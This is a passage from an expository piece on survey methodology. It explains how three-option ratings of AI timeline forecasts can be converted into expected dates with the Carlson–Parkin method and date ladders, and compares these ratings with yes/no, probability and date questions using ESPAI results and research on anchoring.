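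## How can the answers be turned into an expected date?

Suppose fifty engineers rate the statement that AI will carry out month-long software projects by the end of 2030. Thirty (60%) answer "too ambitious", fifteen (30%) "about right" and five (10%) "not ambitious enough". If the engineers follow the basic rule of comparing their central dates with the target date, more than half have a central date after the end of 2030, so the panel's median date is also after the end of 2030. A researcher needs further assumptions or questions to estimate how much later it is.

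### The balance

The simplest summary of the three shares is the *balance*, the share answering "not ambitious enough" minus the share answering "too ambitious". Here it is 10 − 60, or −50 points. The Ifo survey of inflation uses a similar summary. Henzel and Wollmershäuser explain that it scores each "higher" as 9, "about the same" as 5 and "lower" as 1, and publishes the average.

The balance translates directly into years only if every engineer who objects thinks the forecast is wrong by the same amount and all the others think it exactly right. If that amount is three years, a balance of 50% towards "too ambitious" puts the average central date eighteen months after the target. Real objectors will differ about the size of the error, which the balance doesn't measure.

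Very different groups can also have the same balance. Suppose 5% of one panel answer "too ambitious", 90% "about right" and 5% "not ambitious enough", while in another panel the shares are 45%, 10% and 45%. Both balances are zero because the opposing answers cancel out, but 90% of the first panel accept the forecast and 90% of the second reject it.

### The Carlson–Parkin method

Carlson and Parkin (1975), in *Inflation expectations*, devised a method for price surveys that uses the shares separately and carries over easily to forecast ratings. Assume that the respondents' central dates follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and that everyone has the same tolerance band δ. (In the earlier examples σ was the spread of one person's beliefs. Here it is the spread of central dates between people.)

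In the example, 60% of central dates are later than *d* + δ, so 40% are earlier. On any bell curve, the point with 40% below it is 0.253 standard deviations below the mean. Another 10% of central dates are earlier than *d* − δ, and the point with 10% below it is 1.282 standard deviations below the mean. This gives two equations:

*d* + δ = μ − 0.253σ

*d* − δ = μ − 1.282σ

Subtracting the second from the first gives 2δ = 1.028σ, so σ is about 1.945δ. Putting this back into the first equation gives μ = *d* + 1.49δ. For any other shares, let *a* be the point on a standard bell curve with the share *not* answering "too ambitious" below it, and *b* the point with the share answering "not ambitious enough" below it. Then

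σ = 2δ / (*a* − *b*) and μ = *d* − δ(*a* + *b*) / (*a* − *b*).

If the tolerance band is one year, the average central date is about a year and a half after the target, in mid-2032; if it is two years, the average is about three years after the target, at the end of 2033. Both answers fit the three shares exactly, as would the answer for any other band. The ratings of a single statement give the average date's distance from the target, and the spread, only as multiples of δ.

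The formula can give very different dates for panels with the same balance. Shares of 70%, 10% and 20% have a balance of −50, like the first panel, but they put the mean 4.3δ after the target instead of 1.49δ. If δ is one year, the expected date is the spring of 2035 instead of mid-2032. When few people answer "about right", the band must be narrow compared with the spread of opinion, so a balance of −50 implies a much later date.

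### How wide is the band?

Carlson and Parkin assumed that people's expectations of inflation are correct on average over the long run, so they chose the width of the band that made average expected inflation equal average actual inflation. This requires a long series of surveys and outcomes, but a milestone such as AI's first month-long software project happens only once. A researcher could pool many past milestones instead, but would then have to assume that experts get dates right on average, and whether they do is one of the things people most want to know.

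The assumption caused problems even for inflation. When Henzel and Wollmershäuser applied the method to Ifo answers from 1991 to 2004, they got a believable band of 0.27 percentage points for Germany. For France, Britain and the United States the band was negative, which would put the threshold for "higher" below the threshold for "lower". American experts had kept expecting inflation to rise in the early 1990s while it fell, so the method could make them right on average only by reversing the meaning of their answers. The results could also depend heavily on a single survey, and leaving out one Italian survey changed that country's band from 0.65 to −8.19.

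Numerical answers from the same survey are a safer guide. In *Disagreement About Inflation Expectations*, Mankiw, Reis and Wolfers used a University of Michigan survey that had asked American households about the direction of prices since the 1940s, but they had comparable numerical answers only from 1978. They assumed that people who expected prices to change by less than a certain threshold said prices would stay the same. They set the threshold at 1.7%, which made the two kinds of answer agree on average from 1978 to 2001. A researcher with forecast ratings could likewise ask part of the panel for a date. Asking the experts for their thresholds, as Henzel and Wollmershäuser did, requires no assumption about how accurate the experts are.

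### Adding a second target date

A *date ladder*, in which people rate the same capability at several target dates, can also show how wide the band is. The known number of years between the dates provides a scale, which a single statement lacks.

Suppose the fifty engineers also rate the statement with a target date at the end of 2035. If the band is two years, an engineer answers "too ambitious" only if her central date is after the end of 2037. That is four years, or 1.03 standard deviations, after the mean, so about 15% should give this answer if the central dates follow a bell curve. She answers "not ambitious enough" if her central date is before the end of 2033, which is almost exactly the mean, so about 50% should give that answer. A one-year band would give quite different predictions.

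| | If the band is one year | If the band is two years |
|---|---|---|
| Average central date | Mid-2032 | End of 2033 |
| Standard deviation between engineers | 1.9 years | 3.9 years |
| 2035 statement "too ambitious" | 1% | 15% |
| 2035 statement "about right" | 9% | 35% |
| 2035 statement "not ambitious enough" | 90% | 50% |

In a panel of fifty, that is the difference between 45 and 25 engineers rating the 2035 statement "not ambitious enough". Chance is very unlikely to produce a gap that large.

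Two statements provide four independent shares, and there are only three unknowns (μ, σ and δ), so the fourth share can be used to check the assumptions. If it doesn't fit, the researcher can allow the band to be wider for 2035 than for 2030, as the inflation results suggest it might be. But this adds a fourth unknown, which leaves no spare share to check the assumptions.

However, a ladder can't show whether the band is lopsided. One group of respondents might all accept a forecast that is up to two years too early but only one year too late. Another group might have central dates six months earlier and accept a forecast up to a year and a half off in either direction. The two groups would give identical ratings at every target date. To tell them apart, the researcher has to ask some respondents for their thresholds or their dates.

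### Working with intervals

The ladder also narrows down each engineer's central date. With a two-year band, someone who calls the 2030 statement too ambitious and the 2035 statement not ambitious enough has a central date between the end of 2032 and the end of 2033. Someone who calls both too ambitious has a central date after the end of 2037. Statisticians call such data *interval-censored*, because they show the interval in which a value lies but not the value itself. Doctors get the same kind of data when a disease returns between two check-ups.

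To estimate the average date from intervals, a computer tries many combinations of μ, σ and δ and keeps the one that makes the panel's actual answers most probable. The share of engineers who reject 2030 as too early and 2035 as too late is especially informative, because it should be about half if the band is one year but only a tenth if it is two.

The Bank of England's survey of inflation attitudes works in a similar way. It offers eight answers, such as "up by 2% but less than 3%", and states the limits of every answer except "not changed". Murasawa (2017), in *Measuring the Distributions of Public Inflation Perceptions and Expectations in the UK*, estimated the band for "not changed" together with the distribution of people's expectations. The band moved over time and was often strongly lopsided, which he could detect because the other limits were fixed numbers. His estimates of the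 mean were reasonably precise, but his estimates of the distribution's shape often were not, even with about 2,000 people interviewed in most quarters. This was particularly true when most people chose the open-ended top answer, "up by 5% or more". A date ladder that ended in 2030 would have the same weakness if most engineers expected the capability later.

### How precise is a panel of fifty?

If the fifty engineers are a random sample of their field, the balance's margin of error can be calculated by coding their answers as −1, 0 and 1. *Uncertainty and Disagreement of Inflation Expectations* (Zhao, 2021) gives the standard deviation of these values as the square root of the sum of the two outer shares minus the square of the balance. Here this is √(0.7 − 0.25), or 0.67. Dividing by √50 gives a standard error of 9.5 points, so a 95% interval for the balance runs from about −69 to −31.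 In the field as a whole, engineers who find the forecast too ambitious almost certainly outnumber those who find it not ambitious enough.

The average date is less certain. If two engineers switched from "about right" to "too ambitious", the estimate would move by 0.28δ, or nearly seven months with a two-year band. By the usual approximation, the estimate's standard error is 0.40δ, which gives a 95% interval of about 0.7 to 2.3 years after the target with a one-year band, and 1.4 to 4.6 years with a two-year band. These intervals treat the band as known, so they understate the uncertainty when there is only one statement. Such approximations are also poor for small panels or very uneven shares. Loffler (1999), in *Refining the Carlson-Parkin method*, instead derived the method's error from simulations, in which a computer draws many imaginary panels and converts each panel's answers.

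### When the method breaks down

The formula has no solution if nobody chooses one of the outer answers, because a bell curve never falls to zero. Henzel and Wollmershäuser therefore add 1/(2*n* + 1) to the empty category, where *n* is the number of respondents, and subtract it from the opposite one. In a panel of fifty, this is about 1%. The correction is fairly harmless when respondents are split between the other two answers. For example, with shares of 60%, 40% and zero, it puts the mean 1.2δ after the target.

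Henzel and Wollmershäuser's correction for unanimous panels can produce a misleading date. If all fifty engineers answered "too ambitious", it would put the mean about 20δ after the target, which is around 2050 for a one-year band. That date would come entirely from the correction, since the answers show only that everyone expects the capability later than the band allows. A similar problem arose in Italy in July 1996, when all 16 experts expected lower inflation and the converted figure was an extreme outlier. A nearly empty middle category can also distort the figure, as in France in October 2000, when 13 experts expected higher inflation, 7 expected lower and only one expected no change. Henzel and Wollmershäuser left out countries with very small panels, such as Greece, which had six respondents on average.

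A bell curve may also be the wrong shape for dates. Adamczewski reports that when ESPAI asked how many years it would take to reach an even chance of machines doing every task, the median answer was 20 and the 85th percentile was 50, but a few enormous answers raised the mean to 1,310. One remedy is to assume that the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve, which allows a long tail of late dates. If the fifty engineers answered at the end of 2026 and had a two-year band, their shares would imply a median in late 2034 and a mean in late 2040, while both would fall at the end of 2033 under the ordinary curve. The ratings of one statement fit both curves equally well, so the median is safer to report because it depends less on the tail.

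The shape of the assumed distribution may matter more for technology dates than for inflation, because some AI researchers give dates centuries away, while people seldom expect inflation to be hundreds of points from today's rate. Lolić and Sorić (2018) compared 2,688 versions of the Carlson–Parkin method for inflation and found that changing the distribution improved forecasts only slightly. The assumption that people are right on average and the number of possible answers mattered far more. Murasawa, in *Measuring Inflation Expectations Using Interval-Coded Data*, did find that a skewed distribution with long tails fitted Japanese households' answers best, though.

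Neither curve accounts for people who think the capability will probably never arrive. Suppose ten of the thirty engineers who answered "too ambitious" hold this view. The method treats them as expecting a late date. The other forty split 50%, 37.5% and 12.5%, and their mean is 1.0δ after the target instead of 1.49δ. With a two-year band, excluding the ten moves the mean date from the end of 2033 to the end of 2032. A ladder that includes a very distant target date, such as 2100, would help to identify the ten, because they should call that statement too ambitious as well.

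Sometimes the doubters form a separate group. Adamczewski found that when researchers were asked about automating every occupation, their implied probabilities for 2080 and 2100 clustered near zero and near 100%. A single bell curve fitted to such answers would be centred where few of them lie.

### Do the converted answers match people's own numbers?

The best test of the method is to convert people's three-way answers into numbers and compare these with numerical forecasts from the same people. Breitung and Schmeling (2013) did this with stock market forecasts in *Quantifying survey expectations* and found a surprisingly weak correlation. They attributed this to the range of values covered by the middle answer, which was lopsided and changed over time, and found that differences between people mattered little.

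That last finding makes sense mathematically. If bands vary between people but are unrelated to their central dates, some people will answer "about right" more readily than others, which blurs the boundaries between the answers in both directions. The method then overestimates σ but still gets the mean about right, as long as the average band is correct. The mean would shift if the bands were lopsided or if they were linked to the dates, for example if engineers who expect late arrival were also more tolerant.

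Lahiri and Zhao (2015), in *Quantifying survey expectations*, got more hopeful results with the Michigan household survey. They found strong evidence that the bands were not constant, symmetrical or the same for everyone, and that expectations were not right on average. A model that let the thresholds differ between people came closer than the original method to the households' own numbers. When they also replaced the assumption of correct expectations with a calibration that changed over time, the match was good over very different periods. AI forecasts offer much less to calibrate against. Zhao's later model, which builds on this work, also needs outside information, because without it the model estimates expectations only up to an unknown scale. For forecast ratings, a ladder or some numerical dates could provide that information.

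### Disagreement is not uncertainty

Even a perfectly estimated σ measures only how far the engineers' central dates are from one another. With a one-year band, 22% of the fitted curve lies before the end of 2030. This is the share of engineers whose central date is before the target, and it shouldn't be read as the panel's probability that the capability will arrive by then.

To get that chance, the researcher also needs to know how uncertain each engineer is. Zhao defines the variance of a group's combined forecast as the average variance of its members' beliefs plus the variance between their central estimates. If each engineer's beliefs have a standard deviation of eight years, the combined standard deviation is √(1.9² + 8²), or about 8.2 years, and the average probability of arrival by the end of 2030 is 43%. A ministry that took the 22% as its forecast would be using about half the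 engineers' average probability.

Zhao estimated disagreement and uncertainty about inflation from the individual answers of American households, and found that disagreement was usually a reasonable stand-in for uncertainty. But the two diverged at the start of the COVID pandemic, and there is no comparable evidence for AI timelines. Adamczewski recommends showing both disagreement and uncertainty. His combined curve puts the chance of full automation by 2048 at 20%, while a quarter of the researchers put it below 1% and another quarter above 60%.

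## What is gained and lost compared with yes/no, probability and date questions?

Much of this arithmetic would be unnecessary if the researcher asked the fifty engineers for their dates. An example with five hypothetical engineers shows what each format keeps and discards. They all read the statement about month-long software projects in the same way, and they all allow one year on either side of the target date, the end of 2030. Their beliefs follow bell curves with different spreads. They would answer the four kinds of question as follows.

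| Engineer | Date | Spread (σ) | Yes/no | Three-option rating | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | End of 2028 | 1 year | Yes | Not ambitious enough | 98% |
| Ben | Mid-2030 | 1 year | Yes | About right | 69% |
| Chloe | Mid-2031 | 1 year | No | About right | 31% |
| Dan | End of 2032 | 2 years | No | Too ambitious | 16% |
| Eva | End of 2045 | 8 years | No | Too ambitious | 3% |

The yes/no question puts Chloe, who expects a six-month delay, in the same group as Eva, who expects a fifteen-year delay. It also gives Ana no way to say that the forecast is too cautious. The rating lets her say so, and it separates Chloe's small disagreement from Eva's large one. But Dan and Eva still give the same rating, although their dates are thirteen years apart.

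Unlike a yes/no answer, a rating of "about right" also doesn't show whether someone expects the capability by the deadline. Ben thinks it will probably arrive by the end of 2030 and Chloe thinks it probably won't, yet both answer "about right". The yes/no answers show that exactly two of the five expect the capability by the deadline, while a researcher who saw only the ratings could say only that between one and three do.

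The five engineers all give different probabilities, but you can't work out anyone's central date from their probability alone. Someone with a central date at the end of 2038 and a spread of eight years would answer 16%, just like Dan. A single date doesn't show how sure the person is. A researcher who wants both has to ask for several points on each person's curve.

Date questions show how far apart people's forecasts are, and respondents answer without first seeing anyone else's date. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a 2026 survey on when AI would reach 80% success on software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The median answer was 2030 among experts, 2028 among superforecasters (people with outstanding forecasting records) and 2037 among the public. Ratings of a 2030 forecast might have shown that superforecasters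 expected the milestone earlier and the public expected it later, but not that the gaps were two and seven years.

The researcher would also have learned more about the panel of fifty by asking for dates. With a one-year band, the average date estimated from the engineers' ratings had a standard error of 0.40 years, compared with about 0.28 years if they had given the dates themselves. About 24 dates would therefore give as precise an average as fifty ratings, and the researcher wouldn't need to know the width of the band. This assumes that people can report their own dates accurately, which is doubtful.

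### Scoring a probability

Once the target date has passed, a researcher can compare the probabilities with what happened. A common measure is the *Brier score*. It is the square of the difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better.

Ben gave a probability of 69%. If AI completes a month-long project by the end of 2030, his score is (0.69 − 1)², or about 0.10. If it doesn't, his score is 0.69², or about 0.48. Someone who answered 50% would score 0.25 either way.

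People get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe. By Ben's own estimate, he has a 69% chance of scoring 0.10 and a 31% chance of scoring 0.48, which gives an expected score of 0.21. If he exaggerated and said 100%, his expected score would worsen to 0.31, and if he played safe and said 50%, it would worsen to 0.25. Counting correct yes/no answers gives him no such reason to be precise, since a correct "yes" earns the same credit whether he is 51% or 99% sure.

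One outcome is still weak evidence about a forecaster. If the capability arrives in time, Ana's score will be better than Ben's, but she may just have been overconfident and lucky. Luck matters less over many forecasts, and about seven in ten of the events someone rates 70% likely should happen. Short-range forecasts make this kind of check possible, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* applies it to a survey about a single year.

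Dates are harder to score than probabilities because nobody can calculate the error until the capability arrives. If it still hasn't arrived at the end of 2040, Ana's date was wrong by at least twelve years, while Eva's may still be exactly right.

### Was "about right" correct?

Suppose AI first completes a month-long project in June 2031. An engineer who called the 2030 forecast "about right" can say that it was off by only six months. A critic can reply that the forecast was false because its deadline was the end of 2030, so the correct answer was "too ambitious".

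The engineer is right if "about right" means within a year of the target date, and the critic is right if it means within three months or if the target date was a deadline. The answer doesn't show which of these the engineer meant. A researcher who scores the ratings has to choose a meaning, and that choice can change how many of the panel were correct. In the panel of fifty, the fifteen who answered "about right" were correct with a one-year band, and the thirty who answered "too ambitious" were correct with a three-month band.

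Even a band everyone accepts gives crude scores. If the first month-long project came in June 2032, "too ambitious" would be correct under a one-year band. Dan and Eva would both get full credit, although Dan's date was off by six months and Eva's by more than thirteen years. Chloe, whose date was off by only a year, would get none.

A more basic problem is that the rating may not have been a prediction that the capability would arrive within the band. The respondent described earlier, who answered "about right" but gave those two years only a 10% chance, would have no reason to think she had been wrong if the capability arrived in 2036.

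A researcher could avoid most of this by stating in advance that "about right" means arrival within one year of the target date, and asking people to choose the outcome they think most likely. Exactly one of the three answers would then be correct, though it might take until the end of 2031 to know which. But this is a date question with three broad intervals, and respondents would have to think about it much as they would any other date question.

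### How much harder is it to give a number?

The usual argument for the rating is that it is quick and that people who are uncomfortable with numbers can still answer it. Both claims are plausible but need evidence. ESPAI provides some evidence about numerical questions, but it had no three-option ratings to compare them with.

For the 2023 round, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues invited everyone they could reach who had published the year before at six leading AI conferences and journals. They offered $50 for taking part and got a response from 15% of the working email addresses. The survey covered 39 tasks, several occupations and two descriptions of human-level AI, but each person saw only a random selection. For each milestone, people gave three pairs of dates and probabilities.

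Respondents saw six or seven of these milestones on average, so they gave about twenty dates or probabilities, besides answering questions on other subjects. The whole survey took an estimated median of 16 minutes. About 95% of those who started it finished, and on average 96% of those who saw a question answered it. AI researchers don't seem to be put off by having to give numbers, at least when they are paid. Only 73% finished the very similar 2022 survey, so payment and the choice of respondents may matter more than the format.

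Weak evidence also suggests that people find dates harder to give than probabilities. The question that people skipped most often, with 90% answering, asked how many years it would take until AI could fully automate the job of "AI researcher", though people may have skipped it because it concerned their own jobs. Grace and colleagues also discarded 95 answers that lacked a numerical year, compared with 21 that lacked a numerical probability, even though they accepted "never" as a year.

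Grace and colleagues discarded about one answer in thirteen because it appeared mistaken, was incomplete or wasn't a number. In 555 answers, from 206 people, the cumulative probability fell over time, which is impossible. Another 117 came from people who had made this mistake elsewhere, and had three probabilities that added up to 100%, as if the person had divided a single total among the three dates.

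A three-option rating of one statement cannot contain such a contradiction. That is partly an advantage, because people who can't express a belief as a probability may still know whether a forecast seems too early. But an engineer who misunderstood the item would still tick a box, and nobody would notice the mistake. With ESPAI, researchers can at least use the errors to identify which answers to distrust.

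People can also give a probability that is logically possible but doesn't reflect what they think. Grace and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which Ezra Karger and others asked college graduates about the existential risk from AI. Some first saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates were lower than other people's by a factor of nearly a million.

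In *FAQ*, a reply to critics of ESPAI, Grace doubts that AI researchers make errors this large. She argues that someone who believes a risk is 0.0001% and wants to enter a whole number would choose 0% or 1%, not 5%, the median answer to several of ESPAI's questions about extinction. She also points out that researchers who had thought a lot about the subject gave similar or somewhat higher numbers. Milestone questions are less prone to the problem in any case, because most of them don't involve tiny probabilities.

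### Asking for a year or for a probability

Forecasts that look sensible can still depend heavily on how the question is asked. ESPAI tests this by randomly assigning respondents to one of two forms of every milestone question. *Fixed-years questions* ask how likely a milestone is within given periods, such as 10, 20 and 50 years. *Fixed-probability questions* ask how many years it will take for the milestone to reach a 10%, 50% and 90% probability. Because the groups are large and randomly assigned, they should hold much the same beliefs, so a big difference between their answers must come from the form of the question.

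In 2023, the two forms of question gave answers 17 years apart for when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined answers reached a 50% chance after 17 years (2040) on the fixed-probability questions, where people supplied dates, and after 34 years (2057) on the fixed-years questions, where they supplied probabilities. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* had found a gap of the same size a year earlier, with 29 years for people who supplied dates and 46 for people who supplied probabilities.

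The gap appears in the raw answers, so it can't come only from how the analysts combined them. Adamczewski shows that the median of 20 years mentioned earlier came only from people who supplied dates. Other researchers were asked for the probability of reaching the milestone within 20 years, and their median answer was 30%. The pattern was similar for retail sales. The median respondent to the fixed-years questions gave a 50% chance that machines could do a salesperson's job by 2043, but only about 15% of those who supplied dates gave 2043 or later as the year when the chance would reach 50%.

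*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), the earlier version of the paper, says that nobody knows which question form is more accurate, so the survey gives them equal weight. That is a reasonable compromise, but the resulting date lies between two answers that may both be wrong.

The result matters for ratings because a forecast statement also supplies the date. If being given a date is what makes fixed-years answers later, raters may have the same tendency and choose "too ambitious" more often than their own dates would suggest. This is only a guess, since nobody in ESPAI rated a statement. A forecast that machines will do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2048 is eight years later than the date from one form of the question and nine years earlier than the date from the other. The numerical answers therefore don't show whether these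 researchers would move the forecast earlier or later.

### Every task or every occupation

ESPAI also asks about human-level AI in two ways, once as machines that outdo human workers at every *task* and once as machines that do so in every *occupation*. In both cases, it tells people to consider what is feasible and ignore whether anybody would adopt it. Since a job consists of tasks, machines that can do every task should also be able to do every job.

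The answers do not follow this logic. In the 2023 round, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance of reaching the "every task" milestone by 2047 (1,714 respondents) and the all-occupations milestone by 2116 (774 respondents).

Grace and colleagues don't know the reason, but the two questions differ in more than one word. Before the question about all occupations, people estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then thought of a job that would be among the last to be automated. These examples may have reminded them of obstacles. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The 2024 version of the paper adds that some people may have thought of physical work only when they read about occupations, or may, despite the instructions, have given the date when firms would actually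 replace their workers.

The gap has persisted in every round. The fourth round took place in December 2024, but its results appeared only in September 2026. Portfolio (2026), a Hungarian news site, reports that AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 responses and analysed 1,580 of them after removing people it had invited by mistake. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences where the survey finds its participants.

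| Year of survey | Responses | 50% chance: every task | 50% chance: all occupations | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 738 (17%) | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 (15%) | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2,052 (10%) | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

(The percentages are response rates. AI Impacts first reported 2059 for every task in 2022, and small corrections to the data and code later moved it to 2060.)

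Changes over time may be more informative than any one of these dates. From 2022 to 2024 the date for tasks moved 18 years earlier and the date for occupations moved 66 years earlier, so the researchers clearly came to expect both sooner. Repeated ratings could show such a shift, but not its size unless the researcher knew the tolerance band. The direction of change can also depend on the question. Between 2016 and 2022 the date for tasks moved one year earlier, while the date for occupations moved 28 years later.

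In 2023 Grace and colleagues tried a third approach. They asked people how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they started working in it, then extended that rate of progress instead of asking for a forecast. This gave a median of 19 years, close to the 24 years from the combined "every task" answers and far from the 93 years for all occupations. However, the approach assumes a steady pace, and most respondents said that progress had sped up.

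Numerical answers also need assumptions before they yield a headline date, although fewer than ratings do. Grace and colleagues fit a smooth curve to each person's three points and then average the probabilities across people. Adamczewski found that some curves fit badly. For one respondent who gave a 90% chance within 150 years, the fitted curve gave 99.98%. Such errors hardly affected the combined result, but the choice between averaging people's probabilities and taking the median had a large effect.

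Readers usually see only one of the dates. Adamczewski looked at twenty articles that cited the 2023 survey and found seven that gave a date for human-level AI. Six reported only the "every task" date, one reported both, and none reported only the much later date for occupations. Reports of the survey can also change the definition. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes the earlier date as the date for AI that can do most professions as well as a typical person. The researchers were asked about AI that can do every task better and more cheaply, which is a much higher threshold.

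### Which format suits which purpose?

A probability is the most useful answer when a decision depends on the size of a risk. Suppose a ministry could spend €10 million to prepare for AI that does month-long projects, and would lose €100 million if such AI arrived by the end of 2030 and it hadn't prepared. Preparing is worthwhile if the chance of arrival by then is above 10%, so the ministry should prepare if it believes Dan, who puts the chance at 16%, but not if it believes Eva, who puts it at 3%. Both answered "no" to the yes/no question and "too ambitious" in the rating, so neither format would help the ministry decide.

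Dates are better for planning a sequence of events, such as which jobs AI might affect first, and for measuring how far expectations have moved between surveys. ESPAI's results suggest that a researcher with the resources should ask for both dates and probabilities, assign the two question forms at random, and publish the results for each form as well as the combined results.

A yes/no question is enough when only one deadline matters and the researcher wants to count how many people expect the event by then. It is easy to score, but a probability question with the same statement and deadline provides much more information from anyone willing to give a number.

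The three-option rating is most useful for testing an existing forecast or opening an interview, because an answer of "too ambitious" leads naturally to "by how much?" and "why?". It may also help with sorting a large number of forecasts. A researcher with twenty published predictions could ask engineers to rate them all, then ask for dates and probabilities only for the few that matter most or that the engineers disagree about most.

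## How does the wording of a statement change its rating?

Sorting twenty published predictions by their ratings works only if the ratings depend on what the predictions claim, not on how they are worded. Published predictions differ in how many claims they combine, how exactly they define success and whose name is attached to them. Any of these differences can change a rating without changing the respondent's beliefs about the technology. The target date may also change the beliefs themselves.

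### The target date as an anchor

*Anchoring* is people's tendency to give estimates closer to a number they have just considered. In a 1974 experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, participants watched a wheel stop at either 10 or 65. They said whether the percentage of African nations in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, then gave their own estimate. *What Stimuli Are Necessary for Anchoring Effects to Occur?* reports that the median estimate was 25% after the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% after it stopped at 65. The 20-point difference between the estimates was about 36% of the 55-point difference between the anchors.

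The effect is easy to reproduce. *Anchoring and Sleep Inertia* found it in every estimation task with a supplied number except one, the distance between Lisbon and Moscow. Other researchers have found it in judgements about prices and legal cases, according to *Are quality assessments in science affected by anchoring effects?*

A three-option rating is much like the "higher or lower" step of the wheel experiment, with the target date in place of the wheel's number. Suppose seeing the target date moves each engineer's central date a third of the way towards it. If the target date is the end of 2030 and the tolerance band is two years either side, an engineer who would have said mid-2033 would now say summer 2032, and so answer "about right" instead of "too ambitious".

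In general, a pull of a fraction *w* of the distance moves a central date *m* to *d* + (1 − *w*)(*m* − *d*). The new date is later than *d* + δ only if *m* was later than *d* + δ / (1 − *w*). A pull of one third therefore has the same effect on the ratings as widening the band from two years to three.

Suppose the panel of fifty answered without anchoring, and its average date was the end of 2033. Anchoring that moved each panelist's date a third of the way toward the date in the statement would change the shares from 60% "too ambitious", 30% "about right" and 10% "not ambitious enough" to 50%, 44% and 6%. A researcher who converted the new shares with a two-year band would put the average at the end of 2032, a year too early.

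A date ladder can correct this error. If every target date influences raters equally, the ladder gives an estimated band of three years and the original average date. But someone who rates several dates in a row may still be thinking of the first when they rate the third, so it is safer to show each date to a different, randomly chosen part of the panel. Asking engineers for their thresholds wouldn't solve the problem, because they would report the two years they think they allow.

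Nobody appears to have tested whether a printed date pulls people's technology forecasts in this way. A 1938 study by the psychologist Douglas McGregor comes fairly close, but it concerned a quantity rather than a date. He asked 246 people to predict the next year's membership of the Communist Party in the United States, and the middle half of their answers ranged from 100,000 to 1,000,000. When he later gave them past membership figures that were five times too high, the middle half ranged from 160,000 to 180,000. Another 376 people saw the true figures, and the middle half of their answers ranged from 33,000 to 38,000.

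McGregor's participants had good reason to use figures that they took to be facts, whereas the number on a wheel is obviously irrelevant. A forecast's target date falls somewhere between the two. An engineer who shifts her own estimate towards 2030 because she thinks the forecaster probably had good reasons for choosing that date may be learning something, but her rating is then no longer an independent opinion of the forecast. Engineers who have thought about the subject may also shift their estimates less than people guessing at United Nations membership.

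The pull may disappear when a forecast is extreme. In two studies with 184 people in total, Grau and Bohner (2014, *Anchoring Revisited*) found anchoring when the answer to the "larger or smaller" question was unexpected, such as "higher than the high anchor". The effect was weaker or even reversed when the answer was expected. They concluded that people call to mind knowledge that fits the answer they have just given. If this applies to forecasts, a statement that robots will do all housework by next year might push people's dates later. An engineer who has just answered "too ambitious" would also have reasons for delay fresh in her mind, so she may then give a later date than if the researcher had asked for one at the start.

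### Several claims in one sentence

A statement might have three parts: by the end of 2030, AI systems will carry out month-long software projects, most software firms will use them for this, and the price of business software will have halved. If an engineer gives each part a probability of 0.7 and the parts are independent, the whole statement has a probability of 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 0.34.

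An engineer who follows the probability rule with cut-offs of 40% and 60% would rate each part "not ambitious enough" on its own but the whole statement "too ambitious". The parts are unlikely to be independent, because firms can't use systems that don't exist. Depending on how strongly the parts are correlated, the probability of the whole statement could be anywhere from 10% to 70%.

The effect on dates is similar, because the whole statement comes true only when its last part does. Suppose an engineer's central date for each of three independent parts is the end of 2030, with a standard deviation of three years. Her central date for all three together is then mid-2033, so with a one-year band she would accept each part but reject the combination.

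People sometimes judge a combination of events to be more likely than one of those events alone, an error called the *conjunction fallacy*. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), Tversky and Kahneman describe an experiment at a 1982 forecasting conference, where most of the participants were professional forecasters. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would suspend relations that year. The second group gave higher estimates, although the combined event cannot happen without the suspension. The invasion supplies a reason for the suspension and makes it easier to imagine.

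A forecast with a plausible story may get a more favourable rating than a plain one, even though each added detail makes it less likely to come true. For example, "cheaper chips will let AI systems carry out month-long software projects by the end of 2030" also contains a claim about the cause. A careful respondent may reject the forecast because she expects better training methods to be the cause, while another may find it more convincing because it includes an explanation. The researcher can't predict which reaction will be more common.

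When a statement has several parts, its rating doesn't show which part a respondent rejected. If one engineer doubts the technology, a second doubts that firms will use it and a third doubts that prices will fall, all three answer "too ambitious". Pew could separate such objections only by reading people's comments. The simplest remedy is to split the statement and ask for a rating of each part, though the separate ratings won't show how likely the parts are to come true together.

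Joining claims with "or" makes a forecast more likely to come true. If three independent events each have a 70% chance of happening, the chance that at least one happens is about 97%. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon* assessed the forecast that "a tank (or gun, or mortar) will operate unmanned". Most assessors judged it entirely true, but one judged it not true at all. They may have disagreed about the facts, or about whether an unmanned gun was enough to make the forecast true.

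### Possible, achieved or widely used?

A statement's rating can depend on whether it describes what is possible, what has been demonstrated or what is routine. A well-funded laboratory may be able to build a technology years before anyone does so, and ordinary firms may take years more to adopt it. An engineer might expect month-long projects by AI to be possible by mid-2028, demonstrated by mid-2030 and routine in firms by 2034. With a target date at the end of 2030 and a one-year band, he would rate the "possible" version "not ambitious enough", the "demonstrated" version "about right" and the "routine" version "too ambitious". "AI will be able to carry out month-long projects" suggests the first version, while "AI will carry out month-long projects" could mean the second or third.

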